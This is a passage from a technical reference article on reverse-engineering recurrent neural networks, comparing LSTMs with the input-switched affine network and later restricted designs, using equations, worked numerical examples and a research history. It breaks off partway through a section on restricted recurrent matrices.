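# Can recurrent neural networks be completely reverse-engineered? LSTMs, simpler architectures and the evidence

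## Recurrent networks, LSTMs and what complete reverse-engineering would mean

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier inputs. RNNs were the usual choice for text and speech until transformers displaced them in the late 2010s, and recurrent layers have since returned in some large language models. Training sets an RNN's weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Reverse-engineering means recovering that procedure from the weights.

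In *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017), Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain built an RNN with no nonlinearity acting on the hidden state. They concluded that its operation "can in principle be fully understood", and called this "a prospect that remains out of reach for many popular recurrent architectures". The best known of those architectures was the LSTM (long short-term memory), an RNN with a separate memory cell. To judge whether the contrast holds, we need to know which features of an architecture make an RNN hard to analyse, and how far people have got with LSTMs and their relatives.

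The team supported the claim about their own design by working out every part of a 35-unit network that tracks the nesting depth of two kinds of bracket. They offered no proof of the claim about other architectures. Elsewhere in the paper they described most of their analyses as "currently difficult or impossible" with modern nonlinear RNNs, which leaves open the possibility that better methods could change this.

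### How a recurrent network computes

Suppose the task is to predict the next character of a text. The network receives each character as a vector $x_t$ with a single 1 in the position assigned to that character and zeros elsewhere. A plain RNN then updates its hidden state $h_t$ by the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ come out of training, and the network reuses them unchanged at every step. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and it acts on each entry of the vector separately. Many networks use ReLU in its place, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A readout turns the hidden state into scores, one for each possible next character:

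$$l_t = V h_t + d.$$

These scores are the logits. A last function, softmax, exponentiates them and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities.

Multiplication by a matrix followed by addition of a fixed vector is an affine map. A plain RNN therefore alternates an affine map with a squash. Without the squash, the steps would collapse into one another, because two affine maps in a row make a third:

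$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)h + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

Without the squashing function, a thousand steps would reduce to a single matrix and a single vector, but the function rules out that shortcut. An analyst can't simply list the hidden states either. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) points out that N units restricted to 0 and 1 would already have 2^N possible states, and units in actual networks take any value in between.

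The LSTM adds more machinery. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced it to deal with a training problem: in a plain RNN the error signal tends to fade as it travels back through many steps, so the network fails to learn long-range dependencies. Their remedy was a memory cell guarded by gates. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal, so that 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets it through. In the form now in common use, the equations are

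$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \quad \text{(memory cell)}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden state)}$$

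Here σ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The 1997 version had no forget gate. Felix Gers and colleagues added it in 2000, according to the survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). Some versions also let the gates read the memory cell directly.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but simpler, with two gates and no separate memory cell. One gate controls how much of the old hidden state goes into a candidate for the new state, and the other controls how far the state moves towards that candidate.

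A single LSTM cell with invented weights shows the equations at work. Let the input be one number, and let

$$i = \sigma(2x - 4h), \quad f = \sigma(2x), \quad o = \sigma(2x), \quad g = \tanh(x),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state from the step before. Start with the memory cell and the hidden state at zero and feed in the number 1 twice.

| | First input, x = 1 | Second input, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
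| Hidden state from the step before | 0 | 0.516 |
| Input gate i | 0.881 | 0.484 |
| Forget gate f | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Output gate o | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Candidate g | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Written to the cell, i × g | 0.671 | 0.369 |
| Kept from the old cell, f × c | 0 | 0.591 |
| New cell c | 0.671 | 0.960 |
| New hidden state, o × tanh(c) | 0.516 | 0.655 |

At each step, the cell applies a squashing function in five places: the three gates, the candidate, and the cell value on its way out. It also multiplies one changing signal by another in three places: i × g, f × c and o × tanh(c). These products make the cell harder to reverse-engineer because both factors depend on the inputs. Multiplication by a fixed weight doesn't add this difficulty, since it is part of an affine map.

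### Why squashing and multiplying hinder analysis

The effect of an input depends on the network's state when the input arrives. The two inputs in the table are identical, but the first writes 0.671 to the cell and the second writes 0.369. If the sequence had been 0 and then 1, the hidden state would still have been zero when the 1 arrived, and the 1 would have written 0.671.

This makes it hard to divide credit between the inputs. The cell ends at 0.960. One division gives the second input the 0.369 it wrote and the first input the remaining 0.591. But the second input would have written 0.302 more if the first had not partly closed the input gate. Moving that amount from the first input's share to the second's gives 0.289 for the first and 0.671 for the second. Both divisions add up exactly, and nothing in the equations favours either. The same difficulty arises in real LSTMs. In 2017,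 James Murdoch and Arthur Szlam published a method for splitting an LSTM's output into contributions, and Foerster and colleagues describe that method as exact but not unique.

Even without gates, the tanh in a plain RNN makes the effect of an input vary with the state. Adding 1 to a unit whose incoming sum is 0 raises its output from 0 to 0.762, while adding 1 to a sum of 2 raises the output from 0.964 to 0.995. In the input-switched affine network (ISAN) of the 2017 paper, where each input symbol selects its own affine map, an input's contribution does not depend on what came before it.

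A second obstacle is the choice of coordinates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature, so the meaningful quantities in a network may be combinations of units. An analyst would then want coordinates that line up with those combinations. An affine update allows any such change of coordinates. If $R$ converts old coordinates into new ones, the matrix $W$ becomes $RWR^{-1}$ and the network computes the same thing as before.

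An elementwise nonlinearity makes it harder to change coordinates. If two hidden units have incoming values 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. The same pair can be described by its sum, 0, and its difference, 2. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so converting back gives 1 and −1 instead of the correct 1 and 0. The analyst can still write the correct rule in the new coordinates, but it no longer acts on each coordinate separately, so the new coordinates lose the simplicity that made them attractive.

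Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and the network is affine while the pattern of on and off units stays fixed. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it is made up of regions where it is affine, and an analyst can study each region exactly with ordinary linear algebra. The difficulty is the number of regions, since a ReLU RNN with n units running for T steps has up to 2^(nT) on-off patterns. For two units and ten steps that is about a million, though many of the patterns may never occur. An LSTM has no such regions because its sigmoids and tanhs curve everywhere.

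### Three grades of understanding

Researchers who report that they have "understood" a network can mean very different things by it. It helps to separate three grades, a division that is this reference's own:

- **Attribution** tells how much each past input contributed to an output.
- **A mechanism** is a stated algorithm, matched to parts of the network and tested by intervention, which means altering those parts and checking that the behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts.
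- **A full account** is an explanation from the weights that covers the whole network and predicts its accuracy and its errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, holds explanations of tiny networks to a similarly demanding standard.

A toy network shows how far apart these are. It has one unit and no squash,

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

starting from zero. Its inputs are +1 or −1, and its output is the sign of $h_t$. Suppose its makers wanted it to report the majority sign of the last three inputs. On the sequence −1, −1, +1 the contributions are −0.25, −0.5 and +1. They sum to 0.25, so the network answers "plus" and is wrong. That is a perfect attribution, and anyone can produce one for any other sequence in the same way. It still leaves open how often the network is wrong.

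A mechanistic explanation adds that the network outputs only the sign of the newest input. This can be tested by setting the hidden state to zero just before the last input arrives, which leaves the answer unchanged. The full account also gives the reason. Each input's contribution halves with every step back, so the older inputs together always contribute less than 1, and the newest input determines the sign. The network therefore errs exactly when the newest input differs from both of the two before it. On random inputs that happens one time in four, so we can calculate that its accuracy is 75 per cent without running it.

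With one unit, a line of arithmetic is enough to get from attribution to a full account, but a larger network needs more. The ISAN that Foerster and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text has 216 hidden units, 27 matrices (one for each character) and 1,271,619 parameters. They could divide the logits behind each prediction exactly among the earlier characters, so the network meets the standard for attribution. But they measured its error on new text, 1.58 bits per character, by running the network and did not derive it from the weights. The text model therefore has no full account, even though its architecture is the one that "can in principle be fully understood".

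Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish asking why a model made one particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Because either is enough, a researcher who can steer a network reliably but cannot say when it will fail would meet this definition without having a full account of the network.

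### Analysis after training and interpretability by design

Foerster and colleagues distinguish two routes to an interpretable network. In post hoc analysis, researchers train a network in the normal way and then try to understand it. This often produces systems that perform very well but are hard to interpret. Researchers can instead make interpretability a constraint on the design, as with decision trees, but this usually reduces performance somewhat. The ISAN takes the second route.

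The 2017 claim therefore makes an uneven comparison between a network built for analysis and networks built for performance, which people studied only afterwards. Part of the difference may come from the architectures, as the arithmetic of gates and squashing functions suggests, and part from how much effort and method analysts had applied to LSTMs by then.

### Early attempts to read recurrent networks

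Researchers began trying to interpret trained RNNs in the late 1980s, using networks small enough to inspect in full. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, where every path through the diagram spells a legal string. After training the network on 60,000 strings, they tested it on 70,000 random ones, of which only 0.3 per cent were legal. It accepted all the legal strings and rejected all the others. When the researchers grouped the network's hidden states by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar.

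They also found that networks with more hidden units than the task required could perform perfectly on the same tests without forming groups that clearly matched the nodes. The clear match depended on limiting the number of hidden units.

By 1991, researchers were grouping hidden states to extract an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided the range of each hidden unit into a few equal parts, which cut the space of hidden states into boxes. They recorded which box led to which on each input symbol, drew the resulting diagram and merged its redundant states. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated their own extraction method.

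Giles and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated grammar that they had deliberately not looked at. The ten-state automaton that appeared most often across their runs was correct. On the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, it made no errors, while the networks it came from made a few, usually under 1 per cent. This is an excellent result for anyone who wants to learn the grammar, but the automaton is an incomplete account of the network, because it gives the right answer on the strings the network gets wrong and so cannot predict those errors.

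In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen attacked the whole approach of extracting machines from recurrent networks. His counterexample was a network of three tanh units that output A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points in a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region in which the network's state moves. However finely an analyst divides such a space into boxes, states from the same box eventually diverge, so the extracted machine looks random although the network is deterministic. Kolen's network received no input and had no task to learn, so the example proves that extraction can mislead but doesn't show how often it does so for networks trained on grammars.

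His other, more general objection was that the number of regions an observer uses can change the apparent type of machine. He showed that a point moving steadily round a circle generates one class of formal language when the observer records two regions and a more complex class when the observer records three.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count automata extraction as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. They also include Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, which tracked an RNN's hidden state as the network read a sentence word by word.

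LSTMs trained on real text were much larger targets for reverse-engineering. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of a line and declined with each character until the next line break, like a counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and one rose with the depth of indentation. A quotation cell held its value over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

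Karpathy and colleagues called a gate saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were saturated above 0.9 nearly all the time, so their cells accumulated their inputs. But gates in the lowest layer mostly had intermediate values, and the researchers said they struggled to explain this.

This was the first good evidence that LSTMs trained on real data develop interpretable cells. It did not establish a mechanism, because Karpathy and colleagues showed only selected cells and did not alter them to see whether the predictions changed. Their study of errors was more systematic. The best model gave the correct character a probability below one half on 42 per cent of the test text, and they sorted these errors into types. For example, 18 per cent of the errors disappeared with better use of the last nine characters, and 9 per cent involved rare words. But they classified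 the errors after seeing them and did not predict them from the weights. *LSTMVis* (2016), an interactive tool, soon let users explore hidden states instead of relying on fixed pictures.

Foerster and colleagues cited Karpathy's error classes as an example of post hoc analysis. They also cited a 2013 study in which David Sussillo, one of Foerster's co-authors, and Omri Barak used linear approximations to understand RNNs trained on a set of simple tasks.

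## The input-switched affine network, built so that it can be analysed exactly

A linear approximation of a nonlinear network is reliable only near the point where the analyst makes it. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for one by building a network that is affine at every step. The ISAN stores one matrix and one vector for each symbol it can read, and when the symbol $x_t$ arrives it applies that symbol's pair to the hidden state:

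$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Training sets all the matrices and vectors, as well as the starting state $h_0$. Without squashing, the network gets its flexibility from switching matrices. Because of this, weighted finite automata can compute its updates, according to a proof in *Rational Recurrences* (2018).

### One term for each past input

With no nonlinear function between the steps, we can multiply the update out by hand. After three symbols it gives

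$$h_3 = W_{x_3}W_{x_2}W_{x_1}h_0 + W_{x_3}W_{x_2}b_{x_1} + W_{x_3}b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}.$$

Each symbol adds its own vector when it arrives, and the matrices of the later symbols carry that vector forward. The readout $l_t = Vh_t + d$ is affine too, so the logits split in the same way:

$$l_t = d + \sum_{s=0}^{t}\kappa_s^t, \qquad \kappa_s^t = V\,W_{x_t}W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\,b_{x_s}.$$

The term $\kappa_s^t$ is the contribution of the symbol at step s to the scores at step t. For s = 0, the starting state $h_0$ replaces the vector b. The sum is exact for texts of any length.

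A network with two symbols and two hidden units is small enough to follow on paper. Let

$$W_a = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_b = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad b_b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading an "a" halves the first number and then adds 1 to it. Reading a "b" swaps the two numbers and then adds 1 to the second. Start from zero, and let the two hidden values serve directly as the logits for "a" and "b". On the text "a b a" the hidden state runs through (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). The split traces each symbol's share of that result:

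| Symbol | Vector it adds | After the b | After the last a |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Last a | (1, 0) | | (1, 0) |
| Sum | | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

Softmax turns the logits (1, 2) into a probability of 0.73 that the next symbol is "b". Without the first symbol's contribution, the logits would be (1, 1) and the probability would be 0.5.

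If the text had been "b b a", the middle "b" would still have contributed (0, 1), because the symbols before it can't alter its term. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, unrolled an LSTM's memory cell into a similar sum, with products of forget gates in place of products of matrices. But those gates depend on the hidden state, and therefore on earlier inputs.

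Subtracting a symbol's term can give a different result from deleting the symbol from the text. Each symbol adds a vector and also transforms whatever the hidden state already holds, but the split credits the symbol only with the vector and counts the transformation as part of the earlier symbols' terms. In "a b a", subtracting the term for "b" leaves (1, 1). Deleting the "b" and running the network on "a a" gives (1.5, 0), and therefore a different prediction, because the "b" had also moved the first symbol's contribution from one coordinate to the other. If the deleted symbols are at the start of the text, the two methods give the same result (leaving aside the starting state), because the remaining symbols keep exactly the terms they had.

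The terms also depend on where the hidden state has its zero. Suppose we add (1, 0) to every hidden state, adjust $b_a$ and $b_b$ to match, and subtract (1, 0) in the readout. The network's outputs stay the same on every text, but $b_a$ becomes (1.5, 0), $b_b$ becomes (1, 0), and the "b" in "a b a" now contributes (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 1). Changes to the starting state and the readout offset the difference. Training produces one zero point, but any other would give the same behaviour. The ISAN's division of credit, like the LSTM's, is therefore exact but not unique.

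### Changing coordinates

Rotating or stretching the coordinates without moving their zero does leave the terms alone. A change by a matrix R replaces each $W_x$ with $RW_xR^{-1}$, each $b_x$ with $Rb_x$ and the readout V with $VR^{-1}$. In the formula for a contribution, every $R^{-1}$ then stands next to an R and cancels it:

$$VR^{-1}\cdot RW_{x_t}R^{-1}\cdots RW_{x_{s+1}}R^{-1}\cdot Rb_{x_s} = \kappa_s^t.$$

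The network has no squashing function between its matrix multiplications, so an analyst can use whichever coordinates make it easiest to interpret without losing any information.

Foerster and colleagues chose coordinates that separate the part of the hidden state that affects the current logits from the part that doesn't. In the text model, V has 27 rows, one for each possible character, which span a 27-dimensional readout subspace. The researchers called the other 189 dimensions the computational subspace. Information there has no effect on the current logits, but it can affect later ones if a character's matrix moves it into the readout subspace. In the two-unit network, for example, if the readout used only the first number, reading a "b" would move that number out of the readout subspace, and reading a second "b" would move it back.

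### What the split revealed about text

The text model learned to predict the next character of Text8, a body of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The model's transition matrices, each 216 by 216, hold 1,259,712 of its 1,271,619 parameters. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues reported most of their findings about the model in *Intelligible Language Modeling with Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the same paper.

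Their best example is the phrase "annual revenue". After "annual reve", the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The contributions from " reve" alone favour "r", but adding those from " annual" raises "n" above "r", and the model continues correctly. Because the researchers started the network from a hidden state of zero and " annual" stands at the beginning of the text, subtracting its contributions gives the same preference for "r" as running the model on " reve" by itself.

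The contributions of a word's letters add up to one contribution for the word, so the researchers could move from characters to words without any further assumption. While the model was spelling out "than", large contributions came from the earlier words "was" and "higher". Leaving out "was" made the model less confident, and leaving out both made it much less confident. On average, a character's contribution shrank quickly over the first ten or so steps and more slowly after that. Foerster and colleagues hypothesised that the fast decay happens within words and the slow decay across them.

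A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix for the space had much smaller singular values than those for the letters, which suggests that the model forgets much of its history at the end of a word. The split does not include this forgetting in the space's own contribution, because the forgetting shrinks the contributions of everything earlier. Each letter's matrix had one singular value far above the rest, and its direction lined up with the readout for the space. For the letter "a", the size of the hidden state along this direction correlated with the probability the model gave to a space. The researchers concluded that these directions are integral to predicting where words end. The correlation makes that plausible, but they did not alter the direction to see whether the predictions changed.

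The length of the vector $b_x$ that each character adds correlated with how common the character is in the training text. The change of coordinates showed that this correlation came mainly from the computational part of the vector and appeared very little in the readout part. The readout parts fell into two groups, vowels and consonants. The model's simplest predictions can be calculated directly from the weights. Softmax applied to the readout's fixed vector $d$ gives close to the overall frequencies of the characters, and softmax applied to $Vb_x + d$ gives approximately the frequencies of the characters that follow $x$.

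A table of letter pairs would supply those same frequencies. A trained network also uses longer histories, but its weights don't summarise the effects of these in the same way. Ten characters of text select one of 27^10 products of matrices, about 200 trillion, and the researchers had no general description of what these products do. They also found that the ISAN spreads its activity more evenly over its hidden dimensions than a plain RNN or a GRU does, so an analyst can't simplify the task by discarding most of the dimensions. The split also doesn't provide a rule by which "annual" favours "revenue", or a list of the phrases on which a similar preference would produce errors.

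### A network that counts brackets

Foerster and colleagues got much further with their 35-unit bracket network, whose task was to report the current nesting depth. This is a simplified version of a task that *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) used to compare how easily different RNNs learn. Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo worked on both papers.

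The network has to keep a running count of bracket depth and give a separate answer for each depth. An affine map can't test whether a number equals 2, but the network can store the count as a position instead. It needs one place for each possible depth, with a 1 in the place that matches the current depth and zeros in the rest. An opening bracket moves the 1 up a place and a closing bracket moves it down. Each move is multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones, so the network needs no squashing function.

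A delay line is a chain of places that passes a value along step by step. A hand-built counter for one kind of bracket, with depths from 0 to 2, shows how such lines can be used to count. It has six units in two lines of three. The first line holds the count. At every step, the second line copies what the first line held one step earlier, and the readout uses only the second line.

| Symbol read | Count line | Copy seen by the readout | Depth reported |
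|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Opening bracket | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Opening bracket | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Closing bracket | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Some other symbol | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The reported depth is always one step late. In this counter, the count line is the computational subspace and the copy is the readout subspace. We can also predict when the counter fails. If its matrix for an opening bracket leaves a 1 in the top place unmoved, the counter does not count a third unmatched opening bracket. The count then stays too low until enough surplus closing brackets bring both the true depth and the count back to zero.

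The trained network works on the same principle, with counts held in delay lines and a readout that lags one step behind. Its learned weights look nothing like zeros and ones in the coordinates that training produced, so Foerster and colleagues first had to change the basis to separate the parts that handle input, computation and output. In the new basis, the network uses only 24 of its 35 dimensions. They traced how each symbol moves the contents of those 24, and could then claim to have reverse-engineered the whole network.

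Success on this task was partly due to the task itself, because tracking bracket depth up to a fixed limit is a finite-state problem. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that a network whose inputs select its transition matrices can simulate any finite-state machine, even without the added vectors. So training had an exact and simple solution to find, and the researchers knew roughly what a solution had to keep track of before they looked, but neither is true for English text.

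### What the restriction costs

The usual score for a character model is its cross-entropy in bits per character, where lower is better. A score of 1.58 means the model typically gives the correct character a probability of about one third, since 2^−1.58 is 0.33. Giving each of 27 characters equal probability would score 4.75.

| Test | ISAN | Nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|
| Text8, 80,000 parameters | 1.92 | 1.85 (LSTM) |
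| Text8, an intermediate size | 1.71 | 1.68 (LSTM) |
| Text8, 1.28 million parameters | 1.58 | 1.59 (LSTM) |
| Character pairs | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Billion Word Benchmark, similar size | 1.36 | 1.1 |

On Text8 the ISAN starts slightly behind and catches up as the networks grow. But Text8 is a weak test of what the ISAN gave up for interpretability, because even a plain RNN ties with an LSTM on it. The LSTM's scores come from Collins and colleagues, who tuned each architecture with hundreds to thousands of training runs and found that all of them performed almost identically on Text8 when they had the same number of parameters. At the largest size, every network in the comparison scored either 1.58 or 1.59. The ISAN's result in the third row is therefore only weak evidence that interpretability came without a loss of performance, as the 2016 version of the paper presented it.

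The networks' scores do differ on the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger collection of news text. The difference between 1.36 and 1.1 bits means that the nonlinear network gives the correct character about 20 per cent more probability at each step, and that advantage compounds over a sentence. Scores for character pairs are higher because each prediction covers two characters, and the ISAN came second there too. The abstract published in 2017 accordingly claims only "reasonable performance".

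Most of what the ISAN can do comes from the switching. Foerster and colleagues also trained a linear network that uses one transition matrix for all characters, and it scored only 3.1 on Text8. In such a network, a character's contribution depends only on which character it is and how long ago it appeared. The ISAN's matrices let later characters redirect what earlier ones contributed, as the "b" does in the two-unit example.

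They tried removing the vectors $b_x$ as well, and the score rose to 4.1, no better than a model that uses only the letter frequencies. This was a failure of training, since matrices alone can do everything the vectors do if the hidden state has one extra dimension. Ebrahimi and Memisevic found the opposite on tasks that require tracking a state exactly, such as modular addition. The additive terms made no difference in their full model and ruined performance in a version restricted to rotations. The vectors are also useful for analysis, because without them the network is entirely linear and the only term left in the split is the one for the starting state, so credit can no longer be divided between the inputs.

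On that kind of bookkeeping, leaving out the nonlinearity can even help. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained several networks to follow randomly generated finite-state machines on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 500. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their full model scored 1.00 on machines with 25 states and the LSTM scored 0.64. With 50 states, the scores were 1.00 and 0.09. However, they matched the networks by width rather than by parameter count. At a width of 256, the full model needs 256^3 transition weights, almost 17 million, while a standard LSTM of the same width has about half a million.

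### How far the claim holds

The bracket counter supports the claim that an ISAN can "in principle" be fully understood, but only for one small network on one simple task. The text model gives weaker support. Several of its components have a plausible interpretation, but nobody has stated the algorithm by which it predicts text. The qualifier "in principle" matters, because the arithmetic of any network can be inspected. An ISAN has the further advantage that its steps compose into a single affine map, but this was not enough to explain the text model's 27 matrices, each 216 by 216.

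Foerster and colleagues did not test whether an LSTM trained on the same bracket task would be harder to reverse-engineer. LSTMs had already learned a harder version of the task in work by Collins and colleagues, who measured how quickly each architecture trained but did not analyse the solutions. An LSTM could also store a count as a position, or as a steadily rising cell value like the line-length cell that Karpathy found, and an analyst might have been able to read it. The bracket result therefore shows that an ISAN trained on a simple task can be fully understood, but it does not show that the architecture made the difference.

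Large language models also allow nearly exact attribution, at least for a single text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, splits a model's output into one matrix per input token, but the matrices hold only for the text on which he computed them. The ISAN differs in using the same 27 matrices for every text, so what an analyst learns about one of them applies wherever that character appears.

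This reuse depends on a small alphabet. At 216 hidden units, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need more than two billion parameters for the transition matrices alone. Even switching on pairs of characters would take 729 matrices, which would limit the network to about 40 hidden units within the text model's budget of 1.27 million parameters. Continuous inputs, such as sound, have no list of symbols to switch on. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged both problems and suggested building the matrices from shared factors. Ebrahimi and Memisevic similarly compute each symbol's matrix as a weighted blend of a fixed set, so a larger vocabulary no longer multiplies the number of matrices. The parameter count still grows roughly with the cube of the network's width. A factorised version with fewer parameters still followed machines with 25 states perfectly, but its score fell to 0.01 on machines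 with 50.

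## Later recurrent designs that restrict the network to make it readable

The ISAN is readable because it applies no nonlinearity to its hidden state, but it needs a separate matrix for every symbol. Later designers kept some nonlinearity and instead restricted the number of nonlinear units, the recurrent matrix, the information carried between steps, or the size of the whole network. Many of them wanted to learn about a system outside the network, such as a chaotic physical process or an animal making choices. They fitted a network to data from that system and treated what they read in the network as a hypothesis about the system, which could be wrong even if the network was perfectly readable.

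### A few nonlinear units

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, apply a ReLU to only P of the network's M hidden units. The update is

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + h.$$

Here z is the hidden state, A is a diagonal matrix, W connects the units and h is a fixed vector. The function Φ leaves the first M − P entries unchanged and applies ReLU to the other P. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the network has at most 2^P affine regions, however many linear units it has. A network with twenty units could have up to about a million regions if every unit used ReLU, but at most four if only two did.

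With so few regions, an analyst can give each one a letter and write a trajectory as a string. A network with a single unit is enough to try this out:

$$z_t = 2z_{t-1} - 4\max(0, z_{t-1}) + 0.5.$$

L stands for the region below zero and R for the region above it. Starting from −0.4, the state moves to −0.3, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.3, which gives the string LLLRLRLR… The trajectory and the string both end in a cycle of length two. From almost any other starting point between −0.5 and 0.5, neither ever settles into a cycle.

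Brenner and colleagues prove that the match is general. The state settles at a fixed point (a state that the update leaves unchanged) exactly when the string ends in one letter repeated forever. It settles into a cycle exactly when the string ends in a repeating block, and it stays irregular exactly when the string does. The proofs assume that the state never diverges to infinity and that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of size exactly 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it preserves, so the second assumption rules out a unit that holds a value perfectly. Brenner and colleagues expect trained networks to satisfy this assumption almost always.

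They tested the design on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, and on the Rössler system, another standard chaotic system. For both, mathematicians already knew the smallest piecewise-linear version with the right structure, and the trained networks recovered it. The restriction worsened the fit only a little. On these two systems, a larger chaotic system, and recordings of human heart and brain activity, the almost-linear network did at least as well as most competing methods. The first few ReLU units improved the results considerably, and further ones added little. Extra linear units could not make up for having too few ReLUs.

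Once started, these networks ran without input, whereas a language model receives a new symbol at every step. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) later applied the design to sequence benchmarks and a stimulus-selection task from neuroscience, varying the amount of nonlinearity to find out when a task needs it. Even a network with few regions may not have a short explanation, because the number of possible paths through them can multiply with every step.

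### Restrictions on the recurrent matrix

Neuroscientists have favoured simplifying the connections between units while leaving every unit nonlinear. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017), Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks whose connection matrix is the sum of a random matrix and a structured matrix of low rank. A matrix of rank R turns every vector into a combination of R fixed vectors.

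The benefit is easiest to follow without the random part. Take a plain RNN whose recurrent matrix has rank one, so that $W = mn^\top$ for two vectors m and n, and write $v_t$ for the sums that enter the tanh. Then

$$v_t = \kappa_t\,m + Ux_t + b, \qquad \kappa_{t+1} = n^\top\tanh(\kappa_t\,m + Ux_t + b).$$

However many units the network has, the single number κ carries everything it remembers. Suppose there are 100 units, every entry of m is 1, every entry of n is 0.02, and there is no input or bias. The recurrent matrix has 10,000 entries, but the update is just

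$$\kappa_{t+1} = 2\tanh(\kappa_t).$$

κ rises from 0.1 through 0.20, 0.39, 0.75 and 1.27 and settles near 1.915. Starting from −0.1, it settles near −1.915. The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of κ's starting value, and plotting one curve is enough to check this.

All the units in this example are alike. When they differ, each adds its own bend to the curve that takes κ from one step to the next, so a rank-one network can have complicated dynamics. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) extends the idea to units in several populations. A rank-R network without input has R collective variables, and with enough populations these can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system. The restriction therefore limits the number of dimensions but not the shape of the dynamics within them. An analyst can plot dynamics in one or two dimensions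 but has to work much harder with ten. The random part of the original design also has full rank, so if it is added back, κ alone no longer describes the state exactly.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, restrict the matrix differently. (A 2025 training method for large language models has the same name and is unrelated.) They split the hidden units into small groups, usually pairs, and let each unit receive recurrent input only from its own group:

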